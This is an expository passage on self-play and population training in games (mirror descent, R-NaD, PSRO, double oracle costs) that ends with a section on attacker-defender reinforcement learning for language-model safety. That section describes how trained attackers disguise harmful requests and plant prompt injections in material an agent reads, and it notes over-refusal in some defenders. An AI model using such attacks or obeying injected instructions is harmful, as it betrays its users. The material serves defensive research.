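Populations counter cycling by keeping old opponents in training. Regularization instead changes the learner's objective so that the cycles die out. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain how this works in magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and colleagues published in 2023. At each update, it replaces the current policy π_t with the policy π that maximises

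E[q(A)] − α · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here E[q(A)] is the average value of the moves that π chooses, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which might choose all moves with equal probability. The last term limits the size of the update, and a larger η allows larger updates.

Without the pull towards ρ, a learner in weighted rock-paper-scissors circles the equilibrium and drifts further away from it. With the pull, and with small enough steps, the circles shrink until the policy reaches a point where

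π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/α)

The table shows where this point lies in weighted rock-paper-scissors when ρ is the uniform mixture.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

A weaker pull leaves the policy closer to the true equilibrium of 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. But it damps the cycles less, so the learner must take more, smaller steps. A developer can start with a large α and reduce it during training, or let the policy settle, make it the new reference, and repeat.

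Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, takes this second approach. The policy itself approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, so R-NaD doesn't have to store old policies or compute an average. In Stratego, players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues introduced another Stratego agent that combines self-play with search during the game, and they describe it as superhuman. These agents show that the general approach can produce strong play in a large game, but Stratego is far too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so we don't know how close they get to equilibrium.

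Dewey and colleagues trained Solly, their Liar's Poker agent, with R-NaD, so their exploiter tests measure the weaknesses that this kind of self-play leaves. The exploiters used small networks and beat Solly after only a million training steps, while Solly had trained on billions of hands.

Dewey and colleagues also compared two ways of extending R-NaD to three players. One keeps the two-player regularization unchanged, and the other rescales it so that the players' adjusted rewards still add up to zero. In the long run, exploiters scored equally well against agents from both. In the three-player game, the exploiters also did about equally well from every position in the bidding order. They didn't train a league or a PSRO population for the same game, so their results don't show how R-NaD compares with either.

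### Exact measurements in five games

Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO resembles magnetic mirror descent. It maximises reward, limits the size of each update, and usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable moves and so acts much like a pull towards the uniform mixture. They therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because the bonus was too small. Its default weight in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01, less than the weight that had worked for magnetic mirror descent.

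To test this, they wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five fairly large games. One is Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of the board) in which players can't see each other's moves. Each board game has a classical version, where a player who chooses an occupied cell has to try another, and an "abrupt" version, where that player loses the turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

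For each game, Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms with 50 randomly chosen settings each, using three runs of 10 million steps per setting. They then repeated each algorithm's five best settings in ten new runs each, so that the results didn't depend on luck in the first runs. The experiment took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor hours.

| Approach | Algorithms | Exploitability after 10 million steps |
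|---|---|---|
| General policy-gradient methods | PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent | Lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
| Regularized Nash dynamics | R-NaD | Close to the best in a few cases, usually higher |
| Fictitious play | Neural fictitious self-play | Close to the best in a few cases, usually higher |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Mostly much higher |
| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Much higher in every game |

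Direct matches between the algorithms produced a similar ranking. PSRO succeeded only in classical Hex, where it reached an exact equilibrium with several settings, but in only some runs. The first player can always win this game with a fixed plan, so the equilibrium doesn't require mixing strategies. That probably suits PSRO, because a single good best response can be enough.

The ranking applies to these neural-network versions and not necessarily to the procedures behind them. Rudolph and colleagues also ran those procedures without neural networks on the four board games. In three of the games, the best form of regret minimisation reached an exploitability below 0.001 after 512 iterations. Fictitious play was slow even without a neural network, and its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29. In classical Hex, every procedure got very close to zero. Regret minimisation therefore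 works very well when a computer can store every information state. ESCHER must gather its data by playing random moves, so it may see too little of the positions that matter.

The policy-gradient methods were still well short of equilibrium. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues measured magnetic mirror descent's approximate exploitability, on a scale where a win is worth 1, at about 0.14 in classical tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex.

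They don't claim to have shown that policy-gradient methods are generally better. Four of the five games are alike, and they tested only the original forms of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. Later improvements such as Anytime PSRO might have done better. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms kept improving after 10 million steps, so more training could change the ranking. PSRO may benefit most because it has to divide its steps among many separate best responses.

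A newer result from smaller games suggests the opposite. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, trained PPO and PQN on Kuhn and Leduc poker. They used each algorithm both in plain self-play and as the best-response learner in neural fictitious self-play, with 10 million steps and ten runs for each combination. In plain self-play, exploitability tended to fluctuate rather than settle. The fictitious self-play versions did better in both games, although they didn't reach equilibrium in Leduc poker.

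This doesn't refute Rudolph and colleagues, because Reddi and colleagues used the same PPO settings for all their games and didn't compare different entropy weights. The games also require different skills. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in a tiny game depends on learning almost exact probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, an agent needs to play sensibly in a huge number of situations it has never met. Averaging past policies may help more in tiny games than in large ones.

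### Why the results disagree

Exact measurement can reveal differences that a trained exploiter would miss. An exploiter's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, which matters more in some studies than in others. When an exploiter already wins 94% of its games in *Street Fighter*, a perfect one could add at most 6 percentage points, but all the methods did so badly there that their scores barely differ. For Solly, the true exploitability could be far above the measured value.

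The studies also allocate computation differently. Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of steps, which favours methods that train a single policy. Li and colleagues, and Czempin and Gleave, gave their populations many times more computation than the single learners. The small gains in *Street Fighter* and laser tag are therefore stronger evidence against using populations than PSRO's poor results after 10 million steps. The clearest exception is Simple Push, where a population of two opponents made a large difference with three times the computation of self-play.

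Tuning could also account for some of the disagreement. Rudolph and colleagues found that changing only the entropy weight could greatly alter exploitability. Li and colleagues used the same PPO settings for all five methods, which is fair in one sense, but settings that suit a league may not suit independent learners. Better settings might have lowered exploitability for either.

New exploiters often have advantages over the exploiters an agent trained against, because they face a frozen target and can train until they stop improving. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league raised the main agents' Elo, but the league in *Street Fighter* also produced high Elo ratings without making its agents much harder to exploit.

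That league was tiny compared with AlphaStar's, and it had no human games to learn from. Its whole run took about 650 million steps, less than a third of the steps an AlphaStar main agent took between saved copies. A larger league might find and fix many more weaknesses. Rudolph and colleagues didn't test a league, so neither study compares a league with a single learner whose regularization has been carefully tuned.

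## What the methods cost in computation

A larger league might fix more weaknesses, but each extra policy adds to the bill in two ways. The developer has to train it and then measure how well it does against the rest of the population. For K policies, the total is

cost = K · B + [K(K − 1)/2] · g · c

Here B is the average computation needed to train one best response, K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of policies, g is the number of games per pair, and c is the computation needed for one game. Doubling the population doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second.

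AlphaStar's league saved almost 900 players. A population of 900 has 404,550 pairs, so playing 100 games per pair takes about 40 million games. The estimated win rates are still rough, because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 games. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 games per pair, or about a billion games in total.

Vinyals and colleagues trained their league for 44 days, running 16,000 StarCraft games at a time for each of its 12 learners. If every game took ten minutes, this system would need about a day and a half to play 40 million games and more than five weeks to play a billion.

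A league can avoid most of this work because its matchmaking rule uses only part of the table. To choose opponents for 12 learners, AlphaStar's coordinator needed their win rates against the saved players, at most about 10,800 pairs. Training games already supplied many of these results. Ordinary PSRO can't avoid the work because it calculates an equilibrium from the complete table.

### AlphaStar's bill

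Each AlphaStar learner used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. Over 44 days, the 12 learners used

12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days

or about 19 TPU-days per saved player. Half of the TPUs ran the networks during games, and the other half updated them. The games themselves ran on ordinary processors, roughly 150 per learner with 28 cores each. The whole league therefore used about 1,800 of these processors, with some 50,000 cores, and a further set for evaluation games.

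In November 2019, The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* estimated that renting the TPUs would cost $3,244,032 at Google's list price of $8 an hour. The estimate leaves out the ordinary processors and any earlier experiments. DeepMind belongs to the same company as Google's cloud business, so it probably paid less.

Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so three quarters of the TPU time, worth about $2.4 million at list price, went to agents that would never play against people. Exploiters took an even larger share in the Go experiments, and the small *Street Fighter* league needed many times more training than independent learning. Vinyals and colleagues don't report a run that gave the exploiters' hardware to the main agents instead, so we can't tell how much of the league's advantage came from extra computation.

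### Games that need exponentially many policies

Double oracle always ends, but only because it eventually runs out of policies to add. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) examines whether it can need to add that many policies in a game with simple rules.

In one example game, two players each choose a number from 0 to 2^k − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A computer can represent the game with a number of states proportional to k, even though the number of policies doubles with every extra digit.

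At equilibrium, both players choose the highest number. Suppose double oracle starts with both players at 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any higher number wins only 1. In the next round, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on. With 20 digits, the algorithm needs more than a million rounds to reach the top, and exploitability stays at 2 until it gets there. Starting from two random numbers cuts the number of rounds by about two thirds on average, to about 350,000.

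The equilibrium uses a single policy, as in some of the PSRO counterexamples described earlier, and this game doesn't even contain cycles.

Zhang and Sandholm prove similar results for other games, but most of those results depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. The table covers their zero-sum games.

| Game | Policies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Conditions for exponentially many rounds |
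|---|---|---|
| One player guesses the other's k-digit binary number | Exponentially many in k | None, if the equilibrium must be exact |
| Higher number wins, with a bonus for winning by one | 1 | Random starting policies |
| Higher number wins, without the bonus | 1 | Random starting policies and the worst choice among tied best responses |
| One of k small games, drawn at random | 2 | The worst starting policies and the worst choice among tied equilibria and tied best responses |

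In the guessing game, double oracle gets within 0.01 of equilibrium after about 200 rounds, however long the number is, so the game is less of a problem than it looks. In the third game, all higher numbers are equally good responses, and the algorithm is slow only if it always picks the lowest. If it picked one at random, it would reach the highest number in at most about 15 rounds on average, even with 20 digits.

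Only the last game in the table has a separate position for every sequence of moves, as standard models of poker do. The proof for this game fails if the algorithm adds only policies that improve a player's payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in such games if it doesn't make the worst choices at every step.

### Evidence that a few policies are enough

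Zhang and Sandholm also say that double oracle usually finds strong policies after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list. The robot-planning problems described earlier fit this pattern.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) suggests that many policies in large games contain weak moves and never need to be added to the population. In randomly generated games, PSRO got closer to equilibrium than a method that added policies at random, so it seems to find useful policies more often than random selection does.

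They also prove that in a symmetric game, as long as part of the equilibrium is missing from the population, at least one of the missing equilibrium policies doesn't lose to the current mixture. PSRO may still add a different policy. In the number game, for example, the highest number beats every mixture of lower numbers, but the best response is always the next number up.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that a small set of r strategies, out of a player's N, gives higher payoffs than the rest whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm finds these strategies by repeatedly computing best responses, and the computation per round doesn't grow with N.

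This assumption doesn't suit games with many rare exploits. It requires every strategy in the set of r to score higher against every opponent than any strategy outside it, so the set must contain a best response to every possible opponent, including one with an obscure weakness. If different weaknesses need different exploits, r may be very large. Buzaglo and colleagues also cite a 2016 proof by Hazan and Koren that exact best responses alone can't guarantee low regret in every game unless the running time grows with N.

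### Do stronger agents need smaller populations?

The shape of a game might also limit how many policies a learner has to keep at once. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe games as spinning tops, with height representing strength and width representing the number of policies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because average players can have many different styles, each with its own counter. It narrows towards the tip, where skill matters more than style.

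If a game's policies fall into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, cycles can occur only within a layer. A learner keeps a fixed number of policies and repeatedly replaces one with a new policy that beats them all. The new policy can't come from a layer below that of the population's best member, and once the population contains a whole layer, it must come from a higher one. Above the largest layer, the population therefore needs to be only as large as the highest layer it has reached, and the layers get smaller as the learner improves.

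Real games don't divide cleanly into groups, so Czarnecki and colleagues take the policies in the game's equilibrium as the first group, remove them, solve the remaining game to get the second group, and repeat. They prove that if a population contains a whole group, any policy that beats the entire population belongs to a stronger group.

Researchers sampled about 1,000 policies for small games such as 3 × 3 Go and Connect Four by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. When the policies were grouped by strength, the groups in the middle were the largest, and they shrank towards both ends. In simulated training on the sampled policies, small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest policy in almost every game.

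The attack on KataGo is a problem for the layered version of this argument. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats a competent amateur, and the amateur beats the exploiter, so all three must belong to the same layer. Every player who beats the amateur and loses to KataGo must belong to it too, and that covers much of the range of human Go. The top may still narrow somewhere above KataGo's strength, but a developer can't assume that a superhuman program has reached the narrower part.

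The sampled data would probably miss such exploits. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 deterministic policies that behave differently, and Czarnecki and colleagues didn't train any of their 1,000 policies to beat particular opponents. If a rare counter-strategy is missing from the sample, the strong groups can look smaller than they are. Czarnecki and colleagues also use AlphaStar's 900 players, which include exploiters, but they caution that the pattern among these players reflects AlphaStar's training method and may not be the shape of StarCraft.

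Some games clearly have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the groups keep growing as players get stronger, because the best players must mix more and more policies. Kuhn poker seems to behave the same way, so the argument gives little reason to expect smaller populations in poker.

Even where the shape fits, a developer can't tell from it how many policies to keep. Czarnecki and colleagues note that finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which tests the idea on real-world chess data, finds that the smallest population that works doesn't always match the size of the largest group.

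A small population can also take a lot of computation to train. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, a learner could keep one policy at a time and improve at every step, but it would still have to train a million best responses. K in the formula for computation counts every policy the developer trains, including those the learner later discards.

### Training several best responses at once

McAleer and colleagues speed up PSRO by starting later policies before earlier ones have finished. Pipeline PSRO arranges its learners in levels:

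1. The lowest learner trains against the equilibrium mixture of the frozen policies.
2. Each learner above it trains against a mixture of the frozen policies and the learners below.
3. When the lowest learner stops improving, the system freezes it and adds a new learner at the top. The next learner up becomes the lowest, with some training already behind it.

Only the lowest learner can join the frozen policies, and by then it has trained against a fixed mixture, as in ordinary PSRO. The method therefore keeps double oracle's guarantee if the best responses are exact. An earlier parallel version by Lanctot and colleagues keeps training every level, so a late change in a low level can disrupt every level above it. That version also needs one learner for each policy in the final population.

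In Leduc poker with three learners, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all three trained against the same mixture. An exploitability of 0.4 is still high for a game in which each player puts in one chip at the start. The simpler method was only slightly faster than ordinary PSRO across the experiments, so Pipeline PSRO with three learners was probably about twice as fast as ordinary PSRO. If so, it used roughly 1.5 times as much computation in total, because three processors ran for half as long as one would have. McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be less than proportional to the number of learners, since the upper levels train against opponents that keep changing.

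They also used the method on Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. After 820,000 games, it won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs. So the method can run on a large game, but those programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players.

### One network for the whole population

Ordinary PSRO often trains each new network from scratch, so every policy has to relearn the game's basic skills. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) uses a single network for all the policies. The network receives a description of an opponent mixture as an extra input and plays the policy it has learned against that mixture. The policies train at the same time, so a skill learned for one can help the others.

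NeuPL also reduces the computation needed to fill in the payoff table. During training, the network learns to predict the rewards that each policy will earn against each opponent. A second, small model turns these predictions into an estimated payoff for every pair, so the developer doesn't have to play out all the games.

Liu and colleagues report that their method performs better and is more efficient than PSRO, and that it found exploiters of strong opponents that comparable methods missed. The developer must set a maximum population size in advance, although the method may use fewer policies. A new policy gets its own training goal only once the policy before it has entered the equilibrium mixture.

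Sharing a network could also make the population a weaker defence, because policies that share most of their weights may have the same weaknesses. If the network misjudges a position as badly as KataGo misjudged its rings, the estimated payoff table won't show the resulting weakness.

### Sharing games between players

PSRO normally trains each player's best response in separate games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead collects one set of games in which all players use their current mixtures, then computes every player's best response from them. With two players, this halves the number of training games. Pipeline PSRO trains as many best responses as ordinary PSRO. The Minimax Exploiter described earlier saves time within each exploiter's training.

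The records contain only moves that the current mixtures make, but a best response may depend on a move that hasn't been tried. This hardly mattered in Kuhn poker, because the games covered every situation. In Leduc poker, the basic version stopped improving while ordinary PSRO kept improving.

Bighashdel and colleagues therefore add exploration to the recorded games. At each decision, a player follows the current mixture σ with probability 1 − δ and an exploration policy ν otherwise:

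σ̃ = (1 − δ) · σ + δ · ν

Random exploration worked best at δ = 0.1 and did worse than no exploration when δ was above 0.4. Setting ν to the best response that the player was still learning worked better, since this produces more data on promising moves. With δ = 0.5, this version came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with half as many training games. Training the best responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap in accuracy and still took 45% fewer training games than PSRO.

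Exploration weakens the theoretical guarantee. If each learned response is within ε of the best response to the modified mixture, the final result is within

ε + 2Rδ

of equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5, the second term equals R, so the guarantee allows an error as large as the whole payoff range. The good result at this setting therefore rests on the experiments alone.

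The saving also applies only to the first term of the cost formula. In Leduc poker, Bighashdel and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 10,000 training games per best response, which comes to 2 million games for ordinary PSRO and 1 million with shared games. Each player ends up with about 100 policies, giving about 10,000 pairings to test. Filling the payoff table at 100 games per pairing would add a million games to each total and reduce the saving from a half to a third.

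## Attacker and defender training of language models

Language models also have weaknesses that ordinary use rarely exposes. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but unusual wording can still get a harmful answer out of them. Researchers call this a jailbreak. A model that reads web pages or emails for its user is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material and the model follows them.

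Several research groups now use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to cause such failures and a defender model to withstand them. The attacker acts as an exploiter. Its success rate is the share of attacks that produce a failure, so a lower rate means a safer defender.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to play both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats these steps:

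1. The model receives a request, which is harmful in half the cases, and rewrites it as the attacker. It should keep the intent but make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.
2. The same model answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
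4. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, and the model learns from both results.

In Go, the rules determine the winner, but in attacker and defender training a judge does. The judge can be wrong, so either player may learn to exploit its mistakes. Training needs to include harmless requests because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. An attack can be almost any text, so nobody can calculate an exact best response.

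Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender answers every request safely. Suppose a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less than 0. The defender can always refuse, so it scores at least 0 at equilibrium. If some request led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending only that request, so the two policies wouldn't be in equilibrium.

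The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the judge. A defender that refused everything would also be safe in this sense, so a safe model isn't necessarily useful.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training the largest against a learning attacker lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, from 74% to 37%. Training the same model against a fixed set of attacks lowered it only to 51%. The learning attacker increased training time by at most about half.

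Training on the game alone made this model worse at ordinary tasks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues brought it back to 38% by also training the model to imitate its original answers to ordinary requests. But this extra training lost some of the safety gain, since WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often (27% of the time) against the model trained on the game alone.

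### Why the game isn't purely zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that zero-sum scoring makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, but this would teach the defender little about safety. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish is bad for both players.

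The convergence guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle described earlier assume a zero-sum game, so they don't apply to this game. But the defender sees the attack before it responds, an advantage that players of rock-paper-scissors lack. Paulus and colleagues show that if the defender could choose its answer to each request separately, its best answers wouldn't depend on which requests the attacker sent most often. Such a defender would have no reason to cycle. But a real network uses the same weights for every request, so learning to resist one attack can still weaken its response to another.

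AdvGame trains the attacker and defender at the same time as separate networks. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The table shows success rates against three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on requests from the HarmBench safety test.

| Attack method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| TAP | 49% | 40% | 10% |
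| GCG | 62% | 23% | 25% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 56% | 41% | 11% |

PAIR, TAP and GCG are existing automated attack methods that adapt to the target model. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to defend against attacks in natural language, and it did least well against GCG, whose attacks are often unreadable.

They also changed one part of the method at a time. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the model trained with the full method. This rose to 17% when the attacker didn't learn to attack better, 31% when the judge scored each answer separately, and 50% when the training conversations came from the latest networks rather than from versions that used running averages of their weights. A learning attacker therefore helped, but less than the other two features.

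The trained Qwen model kept its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and answered 94% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 100%. A Llama model trained the same way answered only 70% of them, down from 99%, so some of its apparent safety may come from refusing too often.

### Taking turns and starting with a strong attacker

Other methods train the two players in turn, as in the Go experiments. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the defender while the attacker learns, then freezes the attacker while the defender learns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does the same, switching every ten training steps.

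Training starts with the attacker alone, because a defender soon learns to stop weak attacks and then dominates the game. The curricula for Go exploiters serve a similar purpose. After training without this head start, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 22% with it. But the results without it varied widely across three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

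Training against a larger attacker also made the defender safer. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the original Qwen model 86% of the time. The rate fell to 32% after training against an attacker with 7 billion parameters, and to 21% after training against one with 14 billion. General-knowledge scores barely changed, but the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 89% of harmless requests that looked harmful, instead of 96%.

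These rates aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's, since Paulus and colleagues measured 70% for the same original model with a different judge.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that finds one effective strategy has little reason to look for others. In an example from *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an attacker trained against a fixed defender asked about stealing in 55% of its attacks and about killing in another 23%.

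The Red Teaming Game models the contest between attackers and defenders as a game to get more varied attacks, and looks for its equilibrium using the Gamified Red Teaming Solver. This was an early use of double oracle for language models. As in PSRO, both sides keep a population and add a newly trained model in each round. A toxicity model scores their conversations to fill in the payoff table.

Every round includes a new attacker trained from the same initial model, much as AlphaStar's exploiters restarted from the imitation policy. This attacker earns a bonus for conversations that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers.

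Ma and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters. Their game is zero-sum because it scores only toxicity, not helpfulness. They report that training on conversations with several exchanges did less damage to the defender's ability to follow instructions than training on single exchanges.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues don't keep a population of attackers. In Self-RedTeam, training against a learning defender was enough to keep the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers settled on a few approaches even though their defender was also learning. Two techniques for making the attacker's word choices less predictable didn't solve the problem.

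This repetition may explain why a more successful attacker doesn't always produce a safer defender. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two existing methods for training prompt-injection attackers against a 4-billion-parameter model. They then trained one defender on each method's successful attacks and tested both defenders with three new kinds of attack.

| Method | Attacker's success rate in training | Success rate of the strongest new attack afterwards |
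|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 69% | 48% |
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 28% |

PISmith found twice as many successful attacks but produced the weaker defender. Similarly, in the *For Honor* experiments, one method produced more successful exploiters but a weaker main agent. The comparison includes only two methods, so other differences between them may also have mattered.

PIPETTE, the researchers' method, breaks attacks down into reusable components and rewards the attacker for successes that the known components can't explain. This resembles the diversity rewards in PSRO, but the attack must also succeed. Attack methods that kept adapting to the finished defenders succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. The defenders completed ordinary tasks almost as well as the original models.

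### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against the agent in its Atlas web browser. Before choosing a final attack, the attacker can test candidates in a simulator, which shows it the agent's actions and private reasoning. Outside attackers can't see this reasoning.

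When the attacker finds a new kind of weakness, OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and may also change safeguards outside the model. The company released one agent retrained this way to all Atlas users. It doesn't report attack success rates or the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. It also doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. The attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied population of defenders that were also learning. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models.

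The researchers kept several defenders because attackers that faced only one often ended up using a narrow set of attacks. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

In another test, the researchers matched attackers and defenders saved at different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attackers improved without obvious cycling or forgetting. This result doesn't show whether the defenders still resisted old attacks.

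OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In prompt-injection scenarios held out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the new model. On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also wanted to preserve the model's general abilities and avoid unnecessary refusals, but their main results cover only resistance to attacks.

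### Training a new attacker against the finished defender

The low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't show how a newly trained attacker would do. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, but the researchers didn't train it further against GPT-5.6 before this test. KataGo's first patch worked against the original exploiter but not against a retrained one.

The main tests of the smaller models have the same limitation. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders on fixed collections of requests. Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues also used attacks that adapt to the target, which is a harder test. But AdvGame's own attacker had trained alongside the defender, not against the finished version. An adaptive attack that uses several exchanges still succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model in 66% of cases, down from 76%, although the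 results on fixed requests had improved much more.

The experiments support three lessons from training on games. A learning attacker can produce a safer defender than a fixed one, a head start can keep the attacker from falling behind, and a varied set of opponents can lead to more varied attacks. Two other ideas are still mostly analogies with games. One is that a population of past attackers would prevent a language model from forgetting its defences, and the other is that repeated rounds would bring it close to an equilibrium. Ma and colleagues use a population of past attackers, but with small models and a score that leaves out helpfulness.

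A more direct test would freeze GPT-5.6, train GPT-Red against it, and record how much computation GPT-Red needed to raise its success rate. Repeating this after each round of defence would show whether new attacks were taking more computation to find.
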